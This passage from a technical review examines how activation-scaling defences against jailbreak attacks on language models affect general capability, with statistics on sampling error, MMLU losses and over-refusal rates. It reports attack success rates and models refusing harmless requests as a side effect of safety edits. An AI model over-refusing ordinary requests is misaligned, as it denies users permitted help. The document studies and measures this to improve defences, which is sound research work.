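There is no natural threshold above which divergence is unacceptable, and a change in wording may be harmless, so the editor can compare D with its value for an edit known to be acceptable, such as routine rounding of the weights to save memory. Reporting D separately for each kind of text, along with the largest values, also helps, because a low average can include a few passages on which the model has changed completely. High values show where to look for damage, and the editor can then write a test for the ability those passages require.

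### Sampling error

A model's score would be slightly different on another set of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the margin for 95% confidence is 1.96 standard errors on either side.

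The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.2% in Park and colleagues' tests, so the standard error is √(0.682 × 0.318/14,000), or 0.4 points. To compare two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, the editor takes the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives a standard error of 0.56 points for the difference and a margin of 1.1 points. The 3.9-point loss after scaling the chosen heads is far outside this margin, while the 0.8-point loss with random heads is inside it.

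Obidov and colleagues report that Llama scored 53.13%, with a standard error of 1.33 points. That standard error implies about 1,400 questions, and their scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,404, a tenth of the full test. The 95% margin of error on an unpaired difference between two such scores is 1.96 × √2 × 1.33, or about 3.7 points. If an edit lowered the true score by 3 points, an unpaired comparison of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

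Smaller tests have much wider margins. The table uses an accuracy of 50%, at which the margin is widest.

| Test | Questions | 95% margin on an unpaired difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, full | about 14,000 | 1.2 points |
| MMLU, as Obidov and colleagues ran it | 1,404 | 3.7 points |
| GSM8K, as sampled for *The Assistant Axis* | 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| XSTest, harmless requests that look harmful | 250 | 8.8 points |
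| HumanEval, programming problems | 164 | 10.8 points |
| Park and colleagues' attack test | 100 | 13.9 points |

The same calculation applies to the target behaviour. On Llama, Park and colleagues measured attack success rates of 13% after scaling and 8% after the fine-tuning that followed. With 100 requests, the standard errors are 3.4 and 2.7 points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points. The 95% interval for the reduction is −3.5 to 13.5 points, so the two rates are not clearly different.

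Comparing the results request by request would not make this difference statistically significant. In the most favourable case, fine-tuning stopped five more attacks and let no new ones through. If fine-tuning had no real effect, all five changes would go in the same direction one time in 16, which just misses the usual threshold of one in 20. An unpaired test would need about 590 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 13% and 8%. The fall from 42% to 13%, however, is nearly five standard errors.

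The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent. Miller reports that in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the true standard error was three times the one this formula gives. The same problem arises when an editor translates one question into ten languages or rewords one harmful request 20 times. Miller recommends treating all versions of a question as one cluster when computing the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

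### Comparing answers question by question

An unpaired margin of error on the difference between the two models' scores is wider than necessary, because both models answer the same questions. The edited model tends to miss the same questions as the original, so most of the random variation from the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out in the difference.

Let b be the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and c the number that changed from wrong to right. The loss is (b − c)/n, and for a small loss its standard error is approximately

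SE = √(b + c)/n

In a paired comparison, questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the sampling error. Obidov and colleagues' edit lowered Vicuna-13B's MMLU score from 50.43 to 48.79, a net loss of 23 answers out of 1,404. This is well within the margin of error for an unpaired comparison, but a paired comparison could still show that the drop is real if few answers changed.

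| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 | 1.6 points | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| 213 | 190 | 1.6 points | −1.2 to 4.4 |

A net loss of 23 is significant if fewer than about 140 answers changed. That number can't be worked out from the two scores alone, so it is important to save every answer. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes such comparisons from the saved output of lm-evaluation-harness, the program that Park and colleagues used for MMLU.

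The number of changed answers also determines how large a test has to be. For a standard test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a loss of size δ, Miller's formula for sample size reduces here to

n ≈ 7.85 × d/δ²

where d is the share of answers that change. If 5% of the answers change, detecting a loss of one point takes about 3,900 questions. If 10% change, it takes twice as many.

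When the model samples its answers at random, the sampling adds noise, which the editor can reduce by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. Miller advises against reducing it by lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), because that also changes the model's behaviour. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together let the editor detect differences several times smaller.

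Pairing works only if the edit is the sole difference between the runs. Both should use the same prompt format, number of worked examples and harness version. Running the original model twice checks this. If the model always picks its most likely token, the two runs should agree almost exactly, and a larger difference points to a fault in the set-up. With random sampling, the difference shows how much noise to expect.

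### Random heads, strengths and seeds

To learn whether a loss comes from the particular heads chosen, the editor also runs all the tests on the random-head control, ideally with several random draws, each matched to the original edit's effect on the target behaviour. SteerScope uses a similar control, a steering vector built from training examples with shuffled labels.

To match the effects, the editor needs to vary the edit's strength, β. Each multiplier s becomes 1 + β(s − 1), so at β = 0.5 a multiplier of 0.6 becomes 0.8. Testing perhaps five values of β shows whether a weaker edit would keep most of the benefit, and whether the damage grows steadily with β or begins suddenly.

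*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses such a sweep to measure side effects. It first finds how strongly it can steer each behaviour before the text degenerates. For each prompt, it then fits a straight line to the scores at different strengths and takes the slope as the size of the side effect. Because the slope uses every run, it can reveal smaller effects than a single comparison. But it can be misleading if damage begins only beyond a certain strength, in which case the individual scores are more informative.

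Weak edits sometimes improve scores on unrelated tests. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the steering direction removed or reversed these gains, so they came from the particular direction and not from disturbing the model slightly. *The Assistant Axis* also reports small gains at some settings of its method, a limit on how far activations can move along a chosen direction. The best setting lowered the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on the four capability tests combined. However, choosing the best of many settings favours those that scored well on the test questions by chance. Whoever makes the edit should choose its strength on one set of questions and report the results on another.

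A larger test does not reduce the variation between training seeds. Obidov and colleagues repeated their experiment with three seeds. The selected heads differed somewhat, but the averages were almost the same as in the main experiment, with 96.7% of attacks rejected and an over-refusal rate of 9.8%. These repeats did not include MMLU. It also helps to vary the training examples, as Yang and colleagues did with five subsets, because a few examples in a set of 30 or 50 may have a large influence.

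### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

The editor should choose a limit on the capability loss before seeing the results, such as one point on MMLU, and accept the edit only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. A result of "no significant difference" is a poor reason to accept an edit, because a small or noisy test can easily miss a real loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows the recommended approach, with equivalence bounds fixed beforehand.

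Both of the invented Vicuna cases would fail a one-point limit on the loss. In the first, the loss is real and may be as large as 2.6 points, and in the second, the data are consistent with a loss of up to 4.4 points. The second edit would pass under the weaker rule.

Requiring an edit to pass every test makes a harmless edit more likely to fail by chance, so the tests need enough questions. It does not increase the risk of accepting a harmful edit. How much loss to allow on each test depends on how the model will be used. For a model that helps programmers, a small loss in history may be acceptable, but not a small loss in code.

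### How the R-Score combines losses

Some studies combine the side effects into one number. Park and colleagues' R-Score averages three terms:

R = ⅓ [(T − T₀)/(100 − T₀) + 1 − (H − H₀)/(100 − H₀) + 1 − |M − M₀|/M₀]

T is the percentage of toxic requests the model refuses, H is its over-refusal rate and M is its MMLU score. The subscript 0 marks the unedited model. Multiplying by 100 gives the published scores, and the table shows how much each term contributes to them.

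| | Toxic requests | Over-refusal | MMLU | R-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unedited model | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama, scaled | 24.3 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama, scaled and repaired | 22.9 | 15.6 | 33.3 | 71.8 |
| Gemma, scaled | −48.5 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 5.9 |

On Llama, scaling lowered MMLU by 3.9 points, which reduced the R-Score by only 1.9 points. Fine-tuning then recovered the whole MMLU loss, but the fine-tuned model refused slightly fewer toxic requests (96.4%, down from 96.9%) and slightly more harmless ones (66.8%, up from 66.2%). These changes cancelled nearly all of the gain in R-Score, which rose only from 71.6 to 71.8.

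On Gemma, MMLU fell by 21.9 points, from 72.2 to 50.3. This lowered R-Score by 10 points, a small part of its fall from 66.7 to 5.9. Most of the fall comes from the first term, which divides the change in refusals of toxic requests by the largest improvement possible. The unedited Gemma already refused 96.7% of these requests and could improve by only 3.3 points, so a drop of 4.8 points counts as −145%. A one-point drop in these refusals therefore lowers Gemma's R-Score as much as losing 21.9 points on MMLU.

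A model that refused every request but kept its MMLU score would get 33.3 points for toxic requests, none for over-refusal and 33.3 for MMLU. Its total of 66.7 would equal an unedited model's.

Yang and colleagues also average their 11 measures, but they checked how much the result depends on the weights. They recomputed the average with a million random sets of weights to see whether any other method beat a simple prompt on both target effect and side effects. In over 99.8% of draws taken evenly from all possible combinations, none did. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model. Anyone who reports a combined score for a scaling edit can run the same check, and should publish the separate losses alongside the score.

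## What the measurements show about general capability

Depending on the method and the model, scaling activations has caused anything from no measurable loss to the loss of almost half of a model's advantage over guessing on MMLU. The table compares scores before and after scaling in the three main studies. The AttentionSwitch rows show results from training on 30 examples, and their attack success is 100 minus the published rejection rate.

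| Edit and model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGuard, scaling only, Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 13 | 28.9 → 66.2 | 68.2 → 64.3 |
| ASGuard, scaling only, Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 37 | 12.9 → 42.6 | 74.2 → 73.1 |
| ASGuard, scaling only, Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 26 | 70.5 → 72.4 | 72.2 → 50.3 |
| ASGuard, scaling only, OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 17 | 43.5 → 48.8 | 60.5 → 59.5 |
| SEAL, one multiplier per head, LongChat-7B | not measured | not measured | 42.53 → 42.34 |
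| SEAL, one multiplier per channel, LongChat-7B | not measured | not measured | 42.53 → 42.17 |
| AttentionSwitch, Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 → 0.4 | 7.6 → 13.2 | 53.13 → 53.63 |
| AttentionSwitch, DeepSeek-7B | 38.3 → 7.9 | 18.0 → 17.6 | 49.15 → 49.50 |
| AttentionSwitch, OpenChat-3.5-7B | 56.8 → 8.4 | 4.0 → 4.4 | 63.53 → 64.03 |
| AttentionSwitch, Vicuna-13B | 22.2 → 0.2 | 10.8 → 10.8 | 50.43 → 48.79 |
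| AttentionSwitch, Gemma-3-27B | 14.2 → 0.1 | 2.8 → 4.4 | 72.15 → 72.65 |

Guessing alone scores about 25 on MMLU, so losses are given here as a percentage of the part of each model's score above 25. Gemma-2-9B lost 46% of that part, Llama under ASGuard 9% and Vicuna 6%. The other models lost 3% or less, or gained slightly.

### ASGuard's scaling on four models

Park and colleagues got a clear benefit from scaling only on Llama. On the other three models, attack success fell by 11 to 14 points, which is about two standard errors on a test of 100 requests. Three such falls are unlikely to be chance, but the size of each is uncertain. Park and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for Llama, Qwen and OLMo, but Llama lost 3.9 points on MMLU while the other two lost about one point each, which is roughly the test's sampling error.

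The edit was meant to stop past-tense attacks, but it made Llama and Qwen refuse more of everything. Llama's refusals of toxic requests in general rose from 88.5% to 96.9%, and Qwen's from 79.5% to 94.3%, while over-refusal rose by 37 and 30 points. Both rates go up if a model simply becomes readier to refuse, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A measure from signal detection theory separates the two effects:

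d′ = z(T) − z(H)

T is the share of toxic requests that the model refuses, and H is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero. Under the usual assumptions, a general shift towards refusal leaves d′ unchanged.

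| Model | Toxic requests refused (%) | d′ unedited | d′ scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5 → 96.9 | 1.76 | 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5 → 94.3 | 1.96 | 1.77 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 92.5 → 92.8 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.7 → 91.9 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

On Llama and Qwen, most of the change was a general shift towards refusal, with a smaller loss in the ability to tell toxic requests from harmless ones. Gemma, by contrast, refused fewer toxic requests than before and slightly more harmless ones, which a general shift towards refusal cannot explain. Together with the fall in its MMLU score, this looks like general damage to the model.

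That damage may explain some of Gemma's apparent protection against attacks. The judge model counts an attack as successful only if the response answers the harmful request comprehensively, taking clarity, detail and accuracy into account. A model that writes worse answers to everything therefore gets a lower attack success rate.

### Ablation and fine-tuning on the same models

Park and colleagues also ablated the chosen heads and, separately, fine-tuned each model's weights on a mix of ordinary chat and refusals of past-tense requests. The table gives MMLU scores, with over-refusal in brackets.

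| Model | Unedited | Heads ablated | Heads scaled | Fine-tuned, 5% refusals | Fine-tuned, 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 (28.9%) | 65.2 (34.7%) | 64.3 (66.2%) | 67.8 (50.8%) | 67.7 (80.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 (12.9%) | 74.0 (14.6%) | 73.1 (42.6%) | 74.3 (38.8%) | 74.1 (98.5%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.2 (70.5%) | 71.5 (73.6%) | 50.3 (72.4%) | 43.1 (89.0%) | 65.1 (94.9%) |
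| OLMo-2-7B | 60.5 (43.5%) | 60.1 (45.1%) | 59.5 (48.8%) | 59.0 (57.9%) | 58.4 (91.8%) |

Fine-tuning on data with 5% refusals lowered attack success to 21% on Llama, 47% on Qwen, 0% on Gemma and 21% on OLMo. With 30% refusals, the rates were 3%, 0%, 0% and 8% respectively, but the models then refused most of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test.

Gemma's nine chosen heads contributed little to its MMLU score, since removing them lowered it by only 0.7 points. Scaling the same heads lowered it by 21.9 points, so they must have been adding something harmful to the residual stream, not just losing their usual function. On Llama, removing the heads lowered the score by 3.0 points and scaling them lowered it by 3.9, so the loss of their usual function could explain most of the damage from scaling.

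Fine-tuning also damaged Gemma, and the damage was greater when the data contained fewer refusals, so the refusals are unlikely to be the cause. Gemma may be unusually fragile, or the training settings may not have suited it. Four other defences in the same study left its MMLU score within 0.1 points of the original, so it is possible to edit the model without much damage.

On Llama, over-refusal seems to depend mainly on how many attacks a method stops. Excluding preventative fine-tuning, Park and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, including the unedited one, one with random heads scaled and four with other researchers' defences. If we sort these ten by attack success, from 42% down to 0%, over-refusal rises at every step, from 28.9% to 84.8%. Scaling the chosen heads, one of the ten, stopped about as many attacks as RepBend, which trains LoRA matrices to push activations away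 from unsafe states, and caused somewhat less over-refusal (66.2% against 77.9%).

MMLU scores do not follow the same order. Only two of the ten versions lost more than one point, the two in which Park and colleagues ablated or scaled the eleven chosen heads. RepBend's score did not drop. The MMLU loss on Llama therefore comes from editing those particular heads rather than from refusing more in general.

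On Qwen, RepBend did better than scaling on all three measures, with 30% attack success, 12.2% over-refusal and an MMLU score of 74.1, but it lowered the share of toxic requests that the model refused from 79.5% to 75.4%.

### SEAL on other tasks

Lee and colleagues measured MMLU after training SEAL on line retrieval and found losses of 0.2 and 0.4 points, well within sampling error. SEAL trains multipliers for every head, and a steady MMLU score can't show which of them changed, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that SEAL scales only the heads relevant to long-context retrieval. MMLU questions are also very short compared with the 31,000-token texts used in training.

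The RULER results are also somewhat reassuring, because the tests include texts shorter than any in the training data. The scaled model did worse than the unscaled one in only three of 84 comparisons across three models, three tasks and all text lengths. Those three were all on the shortest texts, and the difference was at most 0.9 points.

To test LongChat-7B on questions about real documents, Lee and colleagues trained new multipliers on 50 long trivia examples. The scores on eight sets of questions were as follows.

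| Question set | Unedited | One multiplier per head | One multiplier per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFieldQA, English | 42.52 | 41.99 | 44.02 |
| MultiFieldQA, Chinese | 35.15 | 35.39 | 43.35 |
| NarrativeQA | 20.66 | 20.05 | 19.59 |
| Qasper | 29.16 | 35.56 | 34.86 |
| HotpotQA | 33.12 | 38.77 | 45.13 |
| 2WikiMQA | 23.89 | 23.92 | 32.50 |
| MuSiQue | 14.49 | 18.58 | 22.93 |
| DuReader | 21.66 | 22.92 | 24.52 |

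Thirteen of the 16 scores rose, and the largest drop was 1.1 points. NarrativeQA was the only dataset where both forms of SEAL scored lower.

All of these tasks involve finding information in a text, so they are close to the target behaviour. The evidence on unrelated abilities is a single MMLU result for each form of SEAL, on one model. Those results are for the multipliers trained on line retrieval, not the ones trained on trivia. Lee and colleagues' measure of transfer between RULER tasks adds up the changes over all text lengths, so a gain on long texts could hide a loss on short ones.

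### Stable MMLU scores can hide lost usefulness

The five unedited models in the AttentionSwitch study had an average MMLU score of 57.68. The average was 57.72 after training on 30 examples and 57.66 after training on 120. Only Vicuna got worse, losing 1.64 points in both cases. This could be sampling error, but it is larger than any change AttentionSwitch caused in the other four models. Vicuna also had the largest fall in the share of ordinary harmless prompts answered, from 97.8% to 95.4% with 30 examples and 93.6% with 120. Testing Vicuna on the full MMLU would be worthwhile.

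Across the five models, more training data strengthened the defence but made them less helpful. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 99.1% before the edit to 97.7% with 30 examples and 96.8% with 120, and over-refusal rose, but MMLU scores did not reflect these changes.

The kind of harmful example also made a small difference. When Obidov and colleagues used only plain harmful requests as the 15 harmful training examples, the models rejected 96.4% of attacks and answered 98.5% of harmless prompts. Using only hand-written jailbreaks instead raised rejections to 98.3% but lowered the share of harmless prompts answered to 97.0%.

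A much larger loss appeared when Obidov and colleagues reran the full ASGuard method on OpenChat with 120 examples.

| OpenChat-3.5-7B | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.2% | 99.4% | 4.0% | 63.53 |
| ASGuard | 97.6% | 70.8% | 35.6% | 63.82 |
| AttentionSwitch | 97.4% | 97.0% | 7.6% | 64.53 |

After ASGuard, the model failed to help with 29% of ordinary instructions, up from 0.6%, yet its MMLU score rose slightly, so testing with MMLU alone would have missed the damage. AttentionSwitch stopped almost the same share of attacks on the same model with far less harm, which shows that this protection doesn't require such a large loss.

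We can't tell from the rerun how much of the harm came from scaling, because the full method also fine-tunes the weights. The harm grew with the amount of training. After ASGuard training with 30 examples, OpenChat rejected 75.1% of attacks and still answered 93.6% of harmless prompts. On the other four models, ASGuard changed the share of harmless prompts answered by at most one percentage point, but the rerun's low learning rate may have made the edit too weak to do much good or harm.

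Training can reduce over-refusal and still damage general capability. Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on the same 120 examples. The model then answered 93.2% of harmless prompts, and its over-refusal rate was 5.2%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model. But its MMLU score fell from 53.13 to 24.43, about what guessing would give.

Part of this collapse may come from an inability to take the test rather than a loss of knowledge. Six of the 20 models that Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned, with or without LoRA, scored exactly 24.15 on MMLU, most likely because they chose the same letter for every question. Some of Gemma-2-9B's loss under ASGuard's scaling could have a similar cause, though the model scored 50.3, so it still answered many questions properly. Counting how often the scaled model picked each letter would help to settle this.

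The effect of fine-tuning also depends heavily on the training settings. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for one pass over 1,000 examples, and its MMLU score fell by 0.4 points. Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned it for eight passes over 30 examples, at twice the learning rate. Their model scored 24.15 on MMLU and answered 4.4% of harmless prompts.

### Scaling feed-forward neurons

Studies of individual neurons provide evidence on even smaller edits. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons that contribute more when a model hallucinates, meaning that it gives a plausible but false answer. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they then computed its share of the layer's output at the tokens of the answer:

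contribution of neuron j = |zⱼwⱼ| / |h|

Here zⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ is its weights in the second feed-forward matrix, h is the layer's feed-forward output, and bars denote vector length. A sparse classifier trained on these contributions selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selected about nine of 458,752.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the six models more compliant. They accepted more false premises, followed more misleading context, gave up correct answers more often when a user objected, and answered more harmful requests. The effect was stronger in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones.

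Gao and colleagues took some account of capability when they chose the classifier's sparsity setting, which determines how many neurons it selects. They added the classifier's score for detecting hallucinations to the model's score on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed, and chose the setting with the highest total. This protects trivia knowledge, but the four later tests all measure compliance, so they can't detect damage to other abilities such as mathematics or coding.

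The effect measured in one of those tests, on misleading context, can be a goal for one user and a side effect for another. The model reads a passage containing false statements and answers questions about it, and an answer that follows the passage counts as compliance. Suppressing the neurons makes the model rely less on the passage, which is useful against misinformation but harmful if the user wants answers based on a supplied document. SEAL is designed to strengthen the model's ability to give such answers.

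Two later studies measured accuracy directly. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) scaled hallucination neurons in three models and tested the models on 200 questions in each of six domains, including law, science and code. Setting the neurons to zero changed the error rate by 0.2 points in the domain they came from and by 0.01 points in the others. Tripling their activations changed it by less than half a point. Scaling the neurons neither harmed other domains nor reduced hallucination.

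Vaddi and Vaddi had reason to expect scaling to harm general capability. Classifiers trained on one domain's neurons sometimes did worse than chance in another, so neurons associated with errors in one subject can be associated with correct answers in another. But scaling the neurons caused no measurable loss in their experiment. This is another case of a neuron carrying information about a behaviour without having much influence on it.

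*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that suppressing seven to nine neurons that predict false answers made answers less accurate. Accuracy fell by about 2.4 points on trivia questions and 0.9 points on biomedical ones, a small but statistically significant effect. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers did not lower accuracy, so a few neurons can matter for factual accuracy.

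Damage can grow quickly as more neurons are suppressed. *RACE* (2026) ranks the neurons of Qwen3-4B by their importance for MBPP+, a set of coding problems, and excludes those that also matter for Wikipedia text. It then suppresses a growing share of the remaining neurons in every layer.

| Neurons suppressed in each layer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.10% | 82.9% | 75.9% |
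| 0.25% | 75.6% | 64.3% |
| 0.50% | 40.2% | 59.3% |
| 0.75% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| 1.00% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

These neurons are a worst case because they were selected to be the ones that coding depends on. An edit for another purpose would probably include only a few of them. But the results show that a model can lose an ability almost completely when 1% of its neurons are disabled. A single test can also miss early damage. With 0.10% of neurons disabled, the HumanEval+ score had barely moved, but the MBPP+ score had already fallen by 6 points.

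### Which differences could explain the results

ASGuard's scaling stage, SEAL and AttentionSwitch differ in so many ways that no single difference can account for their MMLU results with any confidence.

| | ASGuard, scaling only | SEAL on LongChat-7B | AttentionSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads scaled | 7 to 11 | all 1,024 | 20% |
| Multipliers | fixed, one per channel | fixed, one per head or channel | input-dependent, one per head |
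| Answers used in training | refusals | facts from the text | refusals and the model's own harmless answers |
| Harmless or unrelated examples | none | none | half |
| Limits on the multipliers | none | none | 1/5 to 5 |
| Tokens scaled | all | all | prompt only |
| Largest MMLU loss | 21.9 points | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |

The number of heads is a poor explanation. SEAL scaled about 100 times as many heads as ASGuard and lost much less.

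The strength of the edit is a more plausible explanation. ASGuard mostly used learning rates five to seven times SEAL's and made more passes over the data. Gemma, the model with the strongest fit, lost the most. AttentionSwitch limits its multipliers. However, none of the three studies measured MMLU at several strengths of the same edit, and differences in strength can't explain why Llama lost almost four times as much as Qwen or OLMo under the same settings.

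Harmless training data probably helps protect ordinary conversation, but it is not necessary for a stable MMLU score, since SEAL's score stayed stable without any. SEAL may have avoided damage because its training answers varied, unlike ASGuard's refusals. To measure the effect of harmless data, someone would have to retrain AttentionSwitch without it.

Obidov and colleagues varied only the granularity of the multipliers and found that one per channel made their models less helpful than one per head, but they did not run MMLU on the per-channel version. In SEAL, the two forms differed by only 0.2 MMLU points. Channel multipliers therefore don't always damage knowledge, and ASGuard's larger losses must have some further cause.

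Input-dependent multipliers could preserve MMLU scores by staying close to 1 on MMLU questions. Obidov and colleagues compared them with fixed multipliers, but again did not measure MMLU. AttentionSwitch scales only the prompt, but this does not explain the MMLU results, because an MMLU question is itself a prompt. The difference could matter for long answers, because ASGuard and SEAL also apply scaling to every token the model writes.

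The loss in capability also depends on the model, but the same model can lose different amounts under different methods. Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.9 points under ASGuard's scaling and none under AttentionSwitch. Small models may be at greater risk. Park and colleagues warn that models such as Phi-3-mini are too sensitive for edits to attention heads, and cite earlier work on steering refusal with sparse-autoencoder features.

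A fairly small experiment on Llama could separate several of these causes. It would scale the same 11 heads in every version, but vary whether the training includes harmless examples and whether each head or each channel has its own multiplier. Each version would need to be tested at several strengths, to compare edits that stop the same share of attacks. In Obidov and colleagues' rerun, ASGuard's training on this model took 33 seconds with 30 examples, so most of the time would go to testing.

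## Why a small edit can damage unrelated abilities

A small scaling edit could harm unrelated abilities in at least five ways. A fixed multiplier acts on every text. The channel it scales may serve several purposes. A few channels carry very large values that the whole model depends on. Normalisation in later layers spreads a change in one channel to the others. If the training loss includes no harmless examples, training can change the multipliers in ways that hurt other tasks. A single edit may involve all five.

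No published experiment seems to have isolated any of these mechanisms as the cause of a drop in MMLU score after a scaling edit. Most of the evidence comes from setting activations or weights to zero, which is more drastic than scaling.

### Fixed multipliers act on every text

A fixed scaling vector applies to requests for recipes as well as jailbreak attempts, and has little effect only where the scaled channels are nearly inactive. It can therefore damage unrelated abilities, but does not always do so. For example, LongChat-7B's MMLU score hardly changed when SEAL scaled every attention head at every token.

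Obidov and colleagues ran the only direct test of this explanation, comparing fixed and input-dependent factors, and their results give it little support. The five models answered almost the same share of harmless prompts with both kinds, and three did slightly better with fixed factors. However, half of the training examples were harmless, which probably kept the fixed factors from taking values that would damage other abilities. The fixed factors also stopped fewer attacks, so they may have been a weaker edit. A better test would train both kinds without harmless examples, match them on attacks stopped, and then measure MMLU scores.

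### Channels shared by several features

A feature is a property of the text that the model tracks, such as the past tense. A model can represent more features than it has channels by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once.

Suppose a channel's activation is h = 3p + 2c, where p is 1 if the text is in the past tense and c is 1 if it is about chemistry. Other channels help later layers tell the two apart. Someone who wants to weaken the past-tense signal multiplies h by 0.3.

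| Text | p | c | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, not chemistry | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Chemistry, present tense | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Chemistry, past tense | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers respond only to values of at least 1, the edit has removed both the past-tense signal and, in present-tense questions, the chemistry signal. Any multiplier changes both signals by the same proportion. Rotating a head's coordinates can separate features that overlap only because the channels are arbitrary. But when there are more features than channels, no choice of coordinates gives every feature its own channel.

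The evidence for harm from shared channels comes from a 2025 study of neurons by Yihong Liu and colleagues, as summarised in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026). The study looked at neurons that encode particular kinds of fact. It found that different kinds shared some neurons, and that switching off the neurons for one kind could affect others.

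The evidence from ASGuard's heads is only suggestive. Park and colleagues trained classifiers to read tense from each head before and after applying the full method. In Qwen and Gemma, only one head in each model became better at separating past from present. The researchers suggest that tense, refusal and harmfulness are more entangled in these models than in Llama, but they did not test whether this entanglement caused a loss of capability.

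An editor can check a suspicious channel by finding the unrelated texts on which it is most active and then scaling that channel alone. If the model gets worse on those texts and the attack also becomes less successful, the channel contributes to both the attack and the model's ability to handle those texts.

### Channels on which the whole model depends

Some channels vary far more than the rest. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, define an outlier dimension as a channel whose variance is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned eight small models on five two-way classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then tried to do each task using only the channel with the highest variance, by checking whether its value was above a threshold.

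In GPT-2, a single channel gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the whole model. In RoBERTa, using one channel lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 71.2%. GPT-2 had mostly the same outlier dimensions whatever the task, so it seems to reuse a few channels for different purposes. Lee and colleagues cite this work as a reason to give each channel its own multiplier in SEAL. It is also a reason for caution, because changing a channel that carries so much information can do a lot of harm.

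Rudman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing these channels sharply lowered performance, though they did not remove any themselves. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) reports a similar result for individual weights that stood out during fine-tuning. Setting them to zero clearly lowered scores on language-understanding tests, while zeroing random weights did not.

Massive activations are rarer and more extreme than outlier dimensions. An outlier dimension is a channel with high variance across texts, while a massive activation is a single value at one channel and one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines massive activations as values above 100 that are also at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 values in a layer's output met this definition. The largest was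 about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

Setting these four values to zero in one layer cut Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Replacing the four values with their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model depends on the values but uses them as constants. In later layers, most of the attention goes to the tokens where they occur.

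A single weight can be responsible for a massive activation. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one such weight, which they call a super weight, in an early feed-forward layer of the original Llama-7B. Removing it shrank the massive activation by 75% and cut average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%, while removing 7,000 other large weights left accuracy at 69.2%. When they removed the weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy recovered only to 50.1%, so the weight also affects accuracy in other ways. They also multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 and found that some amplification slightly improved accuracy.

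Models differ greatly in how much they depend on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero in a wide range of models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
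| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
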